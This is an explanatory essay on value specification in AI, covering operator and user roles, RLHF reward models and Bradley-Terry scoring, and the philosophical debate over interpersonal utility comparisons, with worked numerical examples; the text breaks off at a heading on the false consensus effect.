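# How accurate designers' models of human preferences are, and what their errors mean for specifying values in AI

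## What must a designer know about other people's preferences?

An AI system that serves other people relies on assumptions about what they want. Someone supplies these assumptions by writing rules, fitting a statistical model to people's choices, or leaving an unexamined default in place. Long before chatbots existed, economists, philosophers and statisticians studied how to describe one person's preferences, infer them from behaviour and combine them with other people's. AI developers now face all three problems at once, for people they will mostly never meet. Their task, called value specification, is to state in rules, a reward function or training data what a system should pursue.

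### Designers, operators and users

When an airline puts a chatbot on its website, the designer is the AI company that trained the underlying language model and decided what the training should aim at. The airline is the operator, which pays for access to the model and instructs it through a system prompt, a standing text that customers usually cannot see. The user is the customer who asks about a delayed flight. One person can fill two of these roles, as when a developer builds an app for her own use. Older writers on AI alignment often used "operator" more broadly, for whoever the system should obey.

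*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes almost the same case. The airline's prompt tells the chatbot not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. Anthropic wants the model to comply, because a new employee given the same order would guess at a sensible reason for it (the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays). Anthropic decided in advance that the airline's preference would normally prevail over that of a customer who wants the information.

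The designer makes such decisions knowing almost nothing about the particular customer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes many provisions of the company's written specification as defaults, meaning a "best guess" at good behaviour where neither the user nor the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator) has stated a preference. OpenAI adds that the model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

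### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". On this definition, a preference is a state of mind, and a choice is evidence of it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, which would remove the gap between the two, but most economists did not go that far. The gap matters to the airline because a customer who accepts the chatbot's first suggestion may like it, or may be rushing to catch a flight.

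A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete (she can rank any two options, or call them equal) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). People violate both conditions. For example, someone's preferences are incomplete if she can neither say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, nor call the two equally bad.

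Ordinal utilities represent only the order of a person's preferences, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the numbers 1, 2, 300 are equivalent. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why this is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now beats the first. A system that compares gambles by their average utility therefore needs cardinal utilities, which also represent the relative size of the gaps between outcomes.

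Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps with lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok is

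1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the third city is at 4. Each number in this second set is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one. Both sets rank every lottery over the three cities in the same way, so asking more questions about lotteries could not show that one set is better. They differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

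Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the general result. It requires the traveller's preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions. First, for any option she ranks between two others, there are odds at which she is indifferent between that option and a gamble on the other two. Second, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of a utility function, and her choices determine that function except for its zero and its unit.

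To serve more than one person, a designer needs the two missing pieces. Suppose a second traveller gives exactly the same answers about the lotteries. The three cities may still range from torment to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. A designer with one ticket to Cardiff to give away could not tell from those answers who would gain more from it. Judging that one person has or gains more utility than another is called an interpersonal comparison, and philosophers and economists still dispute what could justify one.

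### Where the designer's model enters the system

Designers build into a system their beliefs about what other people prefer, how those preferences lead to choices, and how to weigh the preferences against each other. They can be wrong about any of the three.

A designer's model of other people's preferences consists of assumptions about what they want. Anthropic's document lists what Claude should attend to in the person it is helping: immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to pick from. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work but doesn't want it rewritten in another programming language. These guesses are sensible, but they are empirical claims about people who aren't present, and some will be wrong for some users. For example, an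 airline's designer might assume that passengers on a cancelled flight want sympathy when most want a rebooking link.

The choice model is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce her observable choices. Designers see clicks, rankings, or demonstrations of a task, and must infer the preferences behind them. Lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show how this inference can go wrong, using an invented AI assistant for scientific peer reviewers. Reviewer A writes 800 words per review and reviewer B writes 400, so the system's builders infer that A is more thorough and collect more data from A. But A is a professor with a light teaching load, and B is a postdoc who writes at midnight after a sixty-hour week. The assistant learns A's style and helps A more. A then uses it more and supplies still more data, while B gradually stops using it. Statisticians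 call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A larger sample does not correct this error, because it makes the estimate more precise but still wrong.

The weighting is how much one person's wants count relative to another's. If the builders of the reviewing assistant pool all past reviews, each reviewer counts in proportion to how many reviews she wrote, which favours senior people at prominent institutions. They could instead weight every reviewer equally, but the estimates would be noisier. Weighting is a value choice even if nobody makes it deliberately, because a pooled dataset contains weights whether or not anyone chose them. The Stanford slides describe every technical choice in the process as a value choice, which seems too strong, since many engineering settings don't affect whose wishes matter.

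Asking users what they want can correct a designer's mistake about the content of their preferences, but it does less to correct a mistaken choice model, because the designer will misread the answers too. A designer who knew every user's preferences perfectly would still have to decide whose should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI makes a related point about relying on more capable models to work out good behaviour for themselves, arguing that intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

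### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way of learning a value specification from people's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. First, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a paid annotator picks the one she prefers. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

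The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one option over another a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If answer x scores 2 and answer y scores 1, then

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(x) - r(y)))) = 1/(1 + exp(-1)) ≈ 0.73.

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most likely, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows in formulas. The penalty for each pick is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose x and 1.31 if she chose y, so improbable picks move the scores most. Some datasets also allow ties, which *RENEW* (2026) codes as 0.5, halfway between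 a win and a loss.

This one line contains a whole theory of human choice, and several of its assumptions bear on what the scores mean.

- **Only differences count.** Add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt and all the predicted choices stay the same. Unlimited comparisons could not recover the missing constant. This is a failure of identifiability, the property that enough data of a given kind would single out one answer.
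- **The unit comes from inconsistency.** A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and nothing more. A trivial improvement that annotators always notice therefore earns a large gap, and a serious one that they often overlook earns a small gap. The model takes reliability of choice for strength of preference.
- **One person's hesitation looks like disagreement among many.** A 73% share for x could come from a single annotator who wavers, or from a hundred annotators of whom 73 are certain of x and 27 are certain of y.
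- **Other options are irrelevant.** The odds between two answers must stay the same when a third becomes available. The Stanford slides point out how much this simplifies learning, since each item then needs only one number. They also list ways in which it fails: a reviewer who has just read two similar papers has less appetite for a third.

In the last stage, training rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the version it started as. Engineers measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two versions' probabilities for possible answers, and they set the weight of the penalty with a coefficient. The reward model serves as a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want, and the penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Another method, direct preference optimisation,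 skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. It still relies on the theory of choice, since its derivation in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Scoring a preference model

Researchers test a preference model by holding back some comparisons from training and measuring how often the model predicts the option people preferred. An accuracy of 74%, for example, means little without a baseline.

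The minimum standard is to do better than chance. Chance agreement is 50% for evenly split pairs, but higher when one side usually wins. Two judges who each favour system A on 90% of samples would agree 82% of the time even if their choices were otherwise random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. If the two judges actually agree on 88% of samples, kappa is (0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82), or 0.33. With evenly split labels, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares language models as judges, reports both raw agreement and kappa for this reason.

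A more demanding standard is inter-rater agreement, or how often two people judging the same pair choose the same winner. It varies greatly with the task. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two language models as judges of 300 generated responses. The scores from its nine human raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can hardly explain a model's departure from them. The title refers to the consistency of the models, which can give the same wrong score every time.

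People's preferences can also change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants said which of two chatbot responses they would rather receive. After three days, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests.

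A model can match more than 68% of a person's answers even if she repeats her own answers only 68% of the time. Suppose she chooses one answer with probability 0.8, independently each day. She then repeats herself with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always names her usual choice would match 80% of her answers. (The maximum is somewhat lower if some of her leanings are stronger than others.) The same arithmetic applies between people. When a population splits 80 to 20, two random members agree 68% of the time, and a model that names the majority's choice is right 80% of the time. A model can therefore beat inter-rater agreement without knowing anything specific about the individual.

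Predicting the group's ranking is easier still. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the pooled verdicts of three language models with human judgements on 100 instructions, each answered by a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. The human annotators preferred the larger version's answer 63% of the time and the pooled models 66%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual instructions. The paper presents this as validation of the pooled verdicts. That reading is generous, because judges picking at random at those rates would agree 54% of the time, which puts kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at about 0.43. The overall win rates were close because the pooled models' mistakes in favour of the larger version nearly cancelled their mistakes in favour of the smaller one.

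Averaging over people helps in the same way. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k - 1)r). With a modest correlation of 0.3, the average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.79. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, which a designer would need to know to serve one particular customer. It does not remove errors that the raters share, such as a tendency to overrate longer answers, however many raters the designer adds.

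## Can one person's preferences be weighed against another's?

Choices between lotteries do not fix the zero point or unit of each person's utility scale, so they cannot show which of two travellers would gain more from a single ticket. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about what could show this, and in 2014 Adler wrote in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that welfare economics still had no agreed solution.

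### The sceptic's argument

Suppose a committee must pick either X or Y for both Ana and Ben. Ana's utility is 1 for X and 0 for Y. Ben's is 0 for X and 0.6 for Y. The total is 1 for X and 0.6 for Y, so a committee that adds up utilities picks X.

If we double Ben's numbers, Y is worth 1.2 to him. This changes only the unit of his scale, so he would still make the same choices. But Y now has the higher total, 1.2 against 1. No choice Ben could make would show whether 0.6 or 1.2 is the right number, yet the committee's decision depends on which one it uses.

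The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons remarked that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another (quoted in List 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). If all the first mind's feelings were stronger in the same proportion, nobody could ever discover the difference.

Lionel Robbins brought doubts about comparing people's preferences into mainstream economics in 1932. Economists of the time often defended redistribution by arguing that an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Robbins accepted that each further pound may matter less to the same person, but he denied that this lets anyone compare what a pound does for two different people, since neither can measure what goes on in the other's mind.

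In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), Robbins explained where his doubts about comparing different people's satisfaction had come from and played down their practical consequences. He did not consider such comparisons nonsense, though later readers often thought he did. He retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins wanted policy to treat the two men as equally capable of satisfaction, but he could not see what observation would prove the Brahmin wrong, so he counted the assumption of equality as ethics rather than economics. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had made a similar concession. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) quotes Bentham comparing the addition of two people's happiness to the addition of 20 apples to 20 pears.

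Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, thought Robbins had conceded too much. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* he argued that "equal" means nothing without a unit and that satisfaction has no unit, so "equal capacity for satisfaction" could not even serve as an ethical assumption. Robbins thought that science could not settle the comparison but a citizen could still make one, whereas Rothbard thought there was nothing to compare.

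### What Arrow excluded and what Sen regained

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow made the sceptical view part of a general framework for collective decisions. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of options into a group ranking, and he set four conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No individual may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options.

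Arrow's rule receives only orderings, so it cannot take account of one person barely caring about the outcome while another cares desperately. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that cardinal utilities alone do not remove the impossibility, but that comparing utilities across people does. Without such comparisons, the rule has to give the same answer after any one person's numbers are stretched or shifted, so the numbers cannot be used to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

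Sen distinguished comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman illustrate both. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is a comparison of levels. The gap between them was larger than the gap between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and a child without one, which is a comparison of units.

Different decision rules need different comparisons. A committee that adds up utilities needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding 5 to both of Ben's utilities raises the totals for X and Y equally. A committee that wants to help whoever is worst off needs to compare levels. If it adds 5 to Ben's utilities, Ana is worse off than he is under either option and it picks X, which is better for her, but if it adds 5 to Ana's instead, Ben is worst off and it picks Y. List adds a third kind of comparison, against a zero line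 that means the same for everyone, such as the border between pleasure and pain. He examines eight assumptions about what can be measured and compared, and finds that rules meeting Arrow's conditions exist under exactly those that make at least one of the three kinds of comparison meaningful.

Sen also argued that comparisons need not be exact to be useful. In his example, Nero played his fiddle while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire made Romans worse off on the whole if other people's losses outweigh Nero's enjoyment at every plausible exchange rate between them. Sen called this partial comparability. For Ana and Ben, let k be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's is worth. Y has the higher total when 0.6k is more than 1, which means k is above about 1.67. If all reasonable values of k lie between 0.5 and 1.5, X is better. If they range from 0.5 to 2, the method ranks neither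 above the other. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) developed a related model in which only some pairs of people's mental and physical states can be ranked.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In two papers from 1953 and 1955, John Harsanyi gave the most influential explanation of where these comparisons come from. He imagined an observer who must choose between X and Y with an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer's choices under uncertainty meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, she will rank the options by the average of Ana's and Ben's utilities. On the original numbers, X averages 0.5 and Y averages 0.3, so she picks X.

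This is a serious argument for adding utilities, because it derives the sum from impartiality and ordinary rules of rational choice. But it doesn't supply a unit for comparing one person's utility with another's. To evaluate her gamble, the observer must already know how being Ana with X compares with being Ben with Y. If Ben's utilities double, the average for Y rises to 0.6 and she changes her choice.

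Harsanyi filled this gap with a similarity postulate. He held that once we allow for differences in people's tastes, upbringing and so on, we should assume that their basic psychological reactions are alike. He defended this assumption as normal scientific practice. If two people behave alike in every relevant observable respect, he considered a hidden difference between them "a completely gratuitous hypothesis" (quoted in List). This is a good answer to Jevons. If two similar people burn their hands and react in the same way, nobody believes that one feels a thousand times more pain than the other.

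The philosopher Donald Davidson replied that scientific caution gives no reason to postulate either difference or sameness. Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument for people who really are alike, but he has difficulty with people who differ. For example, Ana wants X and says so loudly, while Ben wants Y and rarely complains about anything. An observer who applies the postulate has to decide how much of Ana's loudness is temperament and how much is need. The postulate requires her to allow for such differences but doesn't specify how large the allowance should be.

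### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's observer ranks being Ana with X against being Ben with Y. Arrow called such judgements "extended sympathy", and researchers now call the underlying attitudes extended preferences. One person's ranking of these combined alternatives already compares different people's utility levels, and her choices between lotteries over them would also settle the units.

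Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, begin by defending the idea of extended preferences against the charge that it makes no sense. Makena cannot be Laurence, so it is unclear what it could mean for her to prefer being him. In reply, they cite the philosopher John Perry's example of a shopper who knows that somebody is spilling sugar in the supermarket but does not realise that he himself is doing it. When he does realise, he learns something about who he is, and we have no trouble understanding that. They argue that preferences about one's identity are no more mysterious than beliefs about it. Makena can also hold such a preference while knowing who she is, since people often prefer things they know to be false, such as being well when they are ill.

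A problem arises if people's extended preferences differ, but Harsanyi thought that ultimately they could not. If one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, he claimed that they had described the alternatives too crudely. Everyone would rank the alternatives the same way if the descriptions included the genes and upbringing that produced each taste.

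Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that this step confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman use his example of Olga, who values understanding above money, and Neil, who values money above understanding. Olga's upbringing made her prefer not only the academic life but also the whole package of an academic life, academic tastes and the upbringing that led to them. Neil's upbringing did the same for banking. So adding the causes to the description of each life gives them more to disagree about.

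Someone would therefore have to merge the extended preferences of different people, and problems like Arrow's return one level up. Greaves and Lederman set those aside and show that even unanimous agreement can cause trouble. Their argument is abstract, but it fits Olga and Neil. Suppose each could be an academic or a banker, and they hold these views:

- Olga would rather be an academic herself, and Neil would rather be a banker himself.
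- Both think it better to be Olga the banker than Neil the banker.
- Both think it better to be Neil the academic than Olga the academic.

Each of them can hold these views consistently. Olga ranks both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. But if wellbeing follows both each person's preferences about her own life and any preference that everyone shares, the resulting ranking is circular. Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

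A defender of extended preferences could require rational people to accept each person's own view of what is better for her. Olga would then have to agree with Neil that being Neil the banker is better than being Neil the academic. Greaves and Lederman find no good reason for this requirement unless the defender gives up something else. They conclude that a theory built on extended preferences must either override people's preferences about their own lives, leave most comparisons between people undecided, or take an odd form in which no single preference settles what is better without the others.

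Adler avoids part of this by treating the preference for being Makena over being Laurence as a judgement that Makena is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the project of building comparisons out of preferences. The objection seems right, but it only affects people who wanted to use preferences alone. Anyone who thinks that wellbeing consists of pleasure, or of goods such as health and friendship, can base comparisons on those instead.

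### Simulation and convention

In *Simulation and Interpersonal Utility* (1995), Alvin Goldman proposed that people ordinarily compare two others' preferences by mentally simulating each person. A mother deciding which child gets the window seat imagines wanting it as each child does and notices which imagined disappointment is worse. She does not need a theory of utility or a record of their choices. On Goldman's account, her judgement can be justified if the process behind it is reliable, even if she doesn't understand that process, just as people could trust their eyesight before anyone understood optics. The process could be reliable if human minds are built alike, and there are biological reasons to think they largely are.

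This is the most promising reply for anyone who believes that feelings have real intensities, and it explains why everyday comparisons come so easily. Psychologists can test parts of it by checking whether people predict one another's choices and reported feelings. They cannot easily test the part that Jevons doubted, because the mother runs both simulations on her own mind, with her own intensities. If the younger child felt everything twice as strongly but showed it no differently, the mother's simulation would come out the same. The reliability that Goldman attributes to simulation therefore depends on the similarity that Harsanyi postulated.

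List accepts the sceptic's premise but disputes the conclusion. He supposes that researchers had far better evidence than choices, such as a measurement of brain activity that rises with each person's utility. A sceptic could still multiply Ana's utility by ten and fit every reading equally well, by assuming that each unit of her utility produces a tenth as much activity. To rule this out, one must assume that utility and brain activity are related in the same way in everyone, which the readings cannot establish.

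List compares this with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or, with suitable adjustments elsewhere, "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker would decide between them. People translate successfully anyway, because they rely on conventions and a preference for simplicity to choose one scheme. List thinks comparisons of utility can work the same way. One convention is to treat equal outward signs as equal utility unless there is a reason not to. Another is to choose two conditions, such as severe deprivation and having all one could use, and stipulate that each is equally good or bad for everyone. Each person's choices between lotteries then determine the utility of everything in between.

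List shows that comparing preferences between people can be possible even if the evidence does not determine the comparison. His analogy is less reassuring in a dispute over resources. Two translators who adopt different conventions can both hold a conversation about rabbits, but Ana and Ben get different outcomes under different conventions, so each has a reason to object to the one that favours the other.

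### Hausman's challenge

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues against most of these replies at once. He targets the view that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers. On this view, comparing Ira's wellbeing with Jill's means comparing how high Ira is in his own preference ranking with how high Jill is in hers. Their feelings are irrelevant to this comparison, so neither brain activity nor Goldman's simulations can help.

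Hausman argues that if we know only how each person ranks their options, we can compare people only by whether they are at the top of their ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options below a person's position does not locate it more precisely, because anyone can divide one option into several, and lotteries add infinitely many options above and below every position in the middle. Hausman also rejects extended sympathy, which compares people by asking which of them one would prefer to be. He asks whose preference is supposed to count. If bystanders would prefer to be one person rather than another because they judge that person better off, their preference depends on that judgement and so cannot be the basis for it.

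Hausman thinks that if each person's preferences have cardinal utilities with a top and a bottom, the only correct way to compare utilities between people is the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any preference satisfaction, so Jill cannot have less than Ira. Someone who insists that Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable she feels.

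Hausman thinks the zero-one rule, which other writers had defended as a fair way to treat people, often gives implausible results. He measures each person against everything she has ever conceived, so a woman who can imagine great bliss counts as worse off than a neighbour with the same life and less imagination. He concludes from this that wellbeing cannot be the satisfaction of preferences, rather than that the rule is at fault.

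Weintraub's 1996 note, which shares Hausman's title, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that his arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She added that if we must reject every view of wellbeing that does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we will have to reject other plausible views too. The step about the bottom of the scale seems to be one weak point in Hausman's argument. It treats satisfaction as a fraction of a whole, and anyone who believes that some people want things more strongly than others will reject that premise. Hausman can answer that "more strongly than others" has no meaning in terms of each person's ranking. This brings back the dispute between Jevons's reader, who thinks there is a difference he cannot detect, and Rothbard's, who thinks there is none.

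### Five ways to choose a common scale

Someone who has to decide cannot wait for the philosophers to agree. There are several recipes for putting people on one scale, and a second example shows how much depends on them. Ana and Ben now face four options, with these utilities:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

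Option 2 is at least as good as options 3 and 4 for both of them, and strictly better for Ana, so the choice is between options 1 and 2. Let w be the number of Ben's units that one of Ana's is worth. The total is w for option 1 and 0.1w + 1 for option 2, so option 1 has the higher total when w is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In this case, a recipe affects the choice only by putting w above or below that number.

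**Equal range.** Both people's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so the zero-one rule leaves them unchanged and option 2 wins by 1.1 to 1.0. The rule assumes that going from worst to best matters equally to everyone, even if one person is choosing between jobs and the other between sandwiches. When the rule covers only the available options, unlike in Hausman's version, adding an option that nobody wants can also change the winner. If a fifth option is worth 0 to Ana and -0.5 to Ben, Ben's range grows to 1.5. Rescaling his numbers to run from 0 to 1 narrows the gaps between his other options, and option 1 now wins by 1.33 to 1.1. Asking everyone to report on the same scale from 0 to 10 does not avoid the problem, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) note in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, which assumes bounded reports of this kind.

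**Equal variance.** This rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Ana's average is 0.275 and her standard deviation is about 0.42. Ben's are both 0.5. After the division, option 1 is worth 1/0.42, or about 2.38, and option 2 is worth 0.1/0.42 + 1/0.5, or about 2.24, so option 1 wins. Ana gains because most of her utilities are bunched near the bottom of the scale, which makes her standard deviation small and gives her one strong preference more weight. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended the rule in 2020 as the best way to give everyone an equal say. The result has little to do with how much Ana would actually gain, and it depends on which options are on the list, though an equal say is an attractive principle for votes.

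**Just-noticeable differences.** Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count the same for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea an axiomatic basis in 1975. He assumed that society should prefer a change if at least half its members prefer it and the rest do not notice any difference, and he derived a sum of utilities measured in noticeable steps. Suppose Ana can tell apart 20 evenly spaced steps between her worst and best outcomes and Ben can tell apart 10. Then w is 2 and option 1 wins. The recipe needs no assumption about ranges, and psychologists can in principle count the steps. But a wine taster who distinguishes twenty grades of claret need not enjoy it more than someone who distinguishes three. (The unit in a Bradley-Terry reward model, which reflects how reliably annotators choose, has a similar weakness.)

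**Money.** Cost-benefit analysts often add up what people would pay. If Ana would pay £100 to go from her worst outcome to her best and Ben would pay £300, and their payments rise in proportion to their utilities, then w is one third and option 2 ranks higher. But Ben may be willing to pay more only because he is richer. Greaves and Lederman point out that economists who claimed to avoid comparisons by adding up money were in effect assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, however much they already have.

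**A common unit.** Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set out to define exactly when several people's utilities share a unit, using only their preferences. They start from a simple case. Suppose each person's utility is the number of gold coins she holds plus some function of her housing. One more coin then raises anyone's utility by exactly 1, so the coin can serve as the unit. Caradonna and Raines replace the coin with any rule for changing the state of the world by an amount t, provided that a change of s followed by a change of t has the same result as a single change of s + t. If φₜ(x) is what state x becomes after the change, the rule is a unit for a person with utility u when

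u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. Several people's utilities are comparable if one rule is a unit for all of them. Given such a unit, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, meets Arrow's independence condition and uses only differences in utility must add the utilities up.

A common unit has to be good for everyone, so none can exist where no change would benefit everyone. In the first example, with only X and Y and lotteries between them, every change that helps Ana hurts Ben, so there is no common unit. The theory also reveals a problem with measuring losses in money. Caradonna and Raines describe three households, one of them twice as rich as the others, and two taxes on different goods that raise equal revenue. When each household's satisfaction is converted into money at fixed reference prices, the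 tax on the first good does more harm (losses of 1.55 against 1.31). When the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, that tax does less harm (0.65 against 0.88). The rankings differ because the rich household spends most of its income on the first good, and the money measure gives its losses more weight. The monetary figures don't share a common unit, so Caradonna and Raines call adding them up incoherent. Their own unit is not neutral about distribution, however, since it counts 10% more for the rich household as equal to 10% more for a poor one.

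With four options we have the opposite problem, too many possible units. Shifting probability from option 4 to option 2 gives Ana a tenth of what it gives Ben on their original scales, so counting the two gains as equal multiplies Ana's numbers by ten, and option 1 wins by 10 to 2. Shifting probability from option 4 to an even chance of options 1 and 3 gives each of them 0.5, so counting these gains as equal leaves the scales unchanged, and option 2 wins. In this example, for any value of w, some shift of probability would justify it.

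With more people and more varied preferences, the range of permissible scales narrows. For choices between lotteries, Caradonna and Raines find that the main surviving methods are weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi proposed, the equal-range rule, a rule that multiplies utilities, and mixtures of these. Under the multiplication rule, usually named after the mathematician John Nash, the unit does not matter, because doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product. The ranking does depend on where each person's zero is set. With option 4 as everyone's zero, option 1 scores 1 × 0 = 0 and option 2 scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Adding 1 to all of Ben's utilities puts option 1 ahead, by 1 to 0.2. Caradonna and Raines accept that where several units remain, a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose one, and they do not claim that any of them measures what people feel.

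### No fact, or a fact that is hard to know

List separates two claims that sceptics often treat as one. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits more than one answer, and indeterminate if there is also no further fact that makes one of them correct. Jevons's wording suggests only that comparisons are underdetermined, because if one mind really is a thousand times more susceptible than another, the two differ whether or not anyone can tell. Rothbard claimed that they are indeterminate. Who is right probably depends on what utility is. If it is the intensity of a feeling, it is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a man with a migraine feels worse than a woman with an itch. But if utility is only an index of what someone would choose, it is hard to see what fact could make a comparison between two people correct.

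Someone who must set weights will act differently depending on whether there is a fact about how different people's preferences compare. If there is, her weights are estimates that could be wrong, and she has a reason to gather more evidence about people's circumstances and reactions. If there isn't, research will not improve the weights, because there is nothing for them to be accurate about. They are a decision about how to treat people, which she has to defend on grounds such as fairness or the consent of those affected, and she can still be inconsistent or biased towards her friends.

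Even on the more hopeful view, uncertainty about how the units compare is hard to handle, because averaging over it can give different answers depending on whose unit is held fixed. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that one of Ana's units is worth two of Ben's or half of one. Measured in Ben's units, Ana's unit is worth (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 on average, which is above 1.11, so option 1 wins by 1.25 to 1.125. Measured in Ana's units, Ben's unit is also worth 1.25 on average, and option 2 wins by 1.35 to 1. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, and they give her no reason to fix one person's unit rather than the other's. Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem, after a puzzle about swapping envelopes of money that has the same structure.

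With Sen's partial comparability, a designer can avoid the averaging by checking whether the same option wins throughout the range of w that she can defend. Option 2 wins throughout a range from 0.7 to 1.05, and it also wins under the zero-one rule and with the money figures above. A believer in hidden facts can read the range as the limits of her knowledge, and a sceptic can read it as the limits of what he would be willing to defend to both Ana and Ben. If the range extends past 1.11 on both readings, neither has a ranking, and they will need another way to choose, such as a vote, a coin toss or a bargain between Ana and Ben.

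## How well do people predict what others prefer?

If Goldman is right that people understand others by simulating them, people should predict others' choices fairly well. Designers rely on the same ability when they ask what they would want from a product. Psychologists call it projection when people use their own preferences as evidence of someone else's, and have long disagreed about how much of a mistake it is.

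### The false consensus effect

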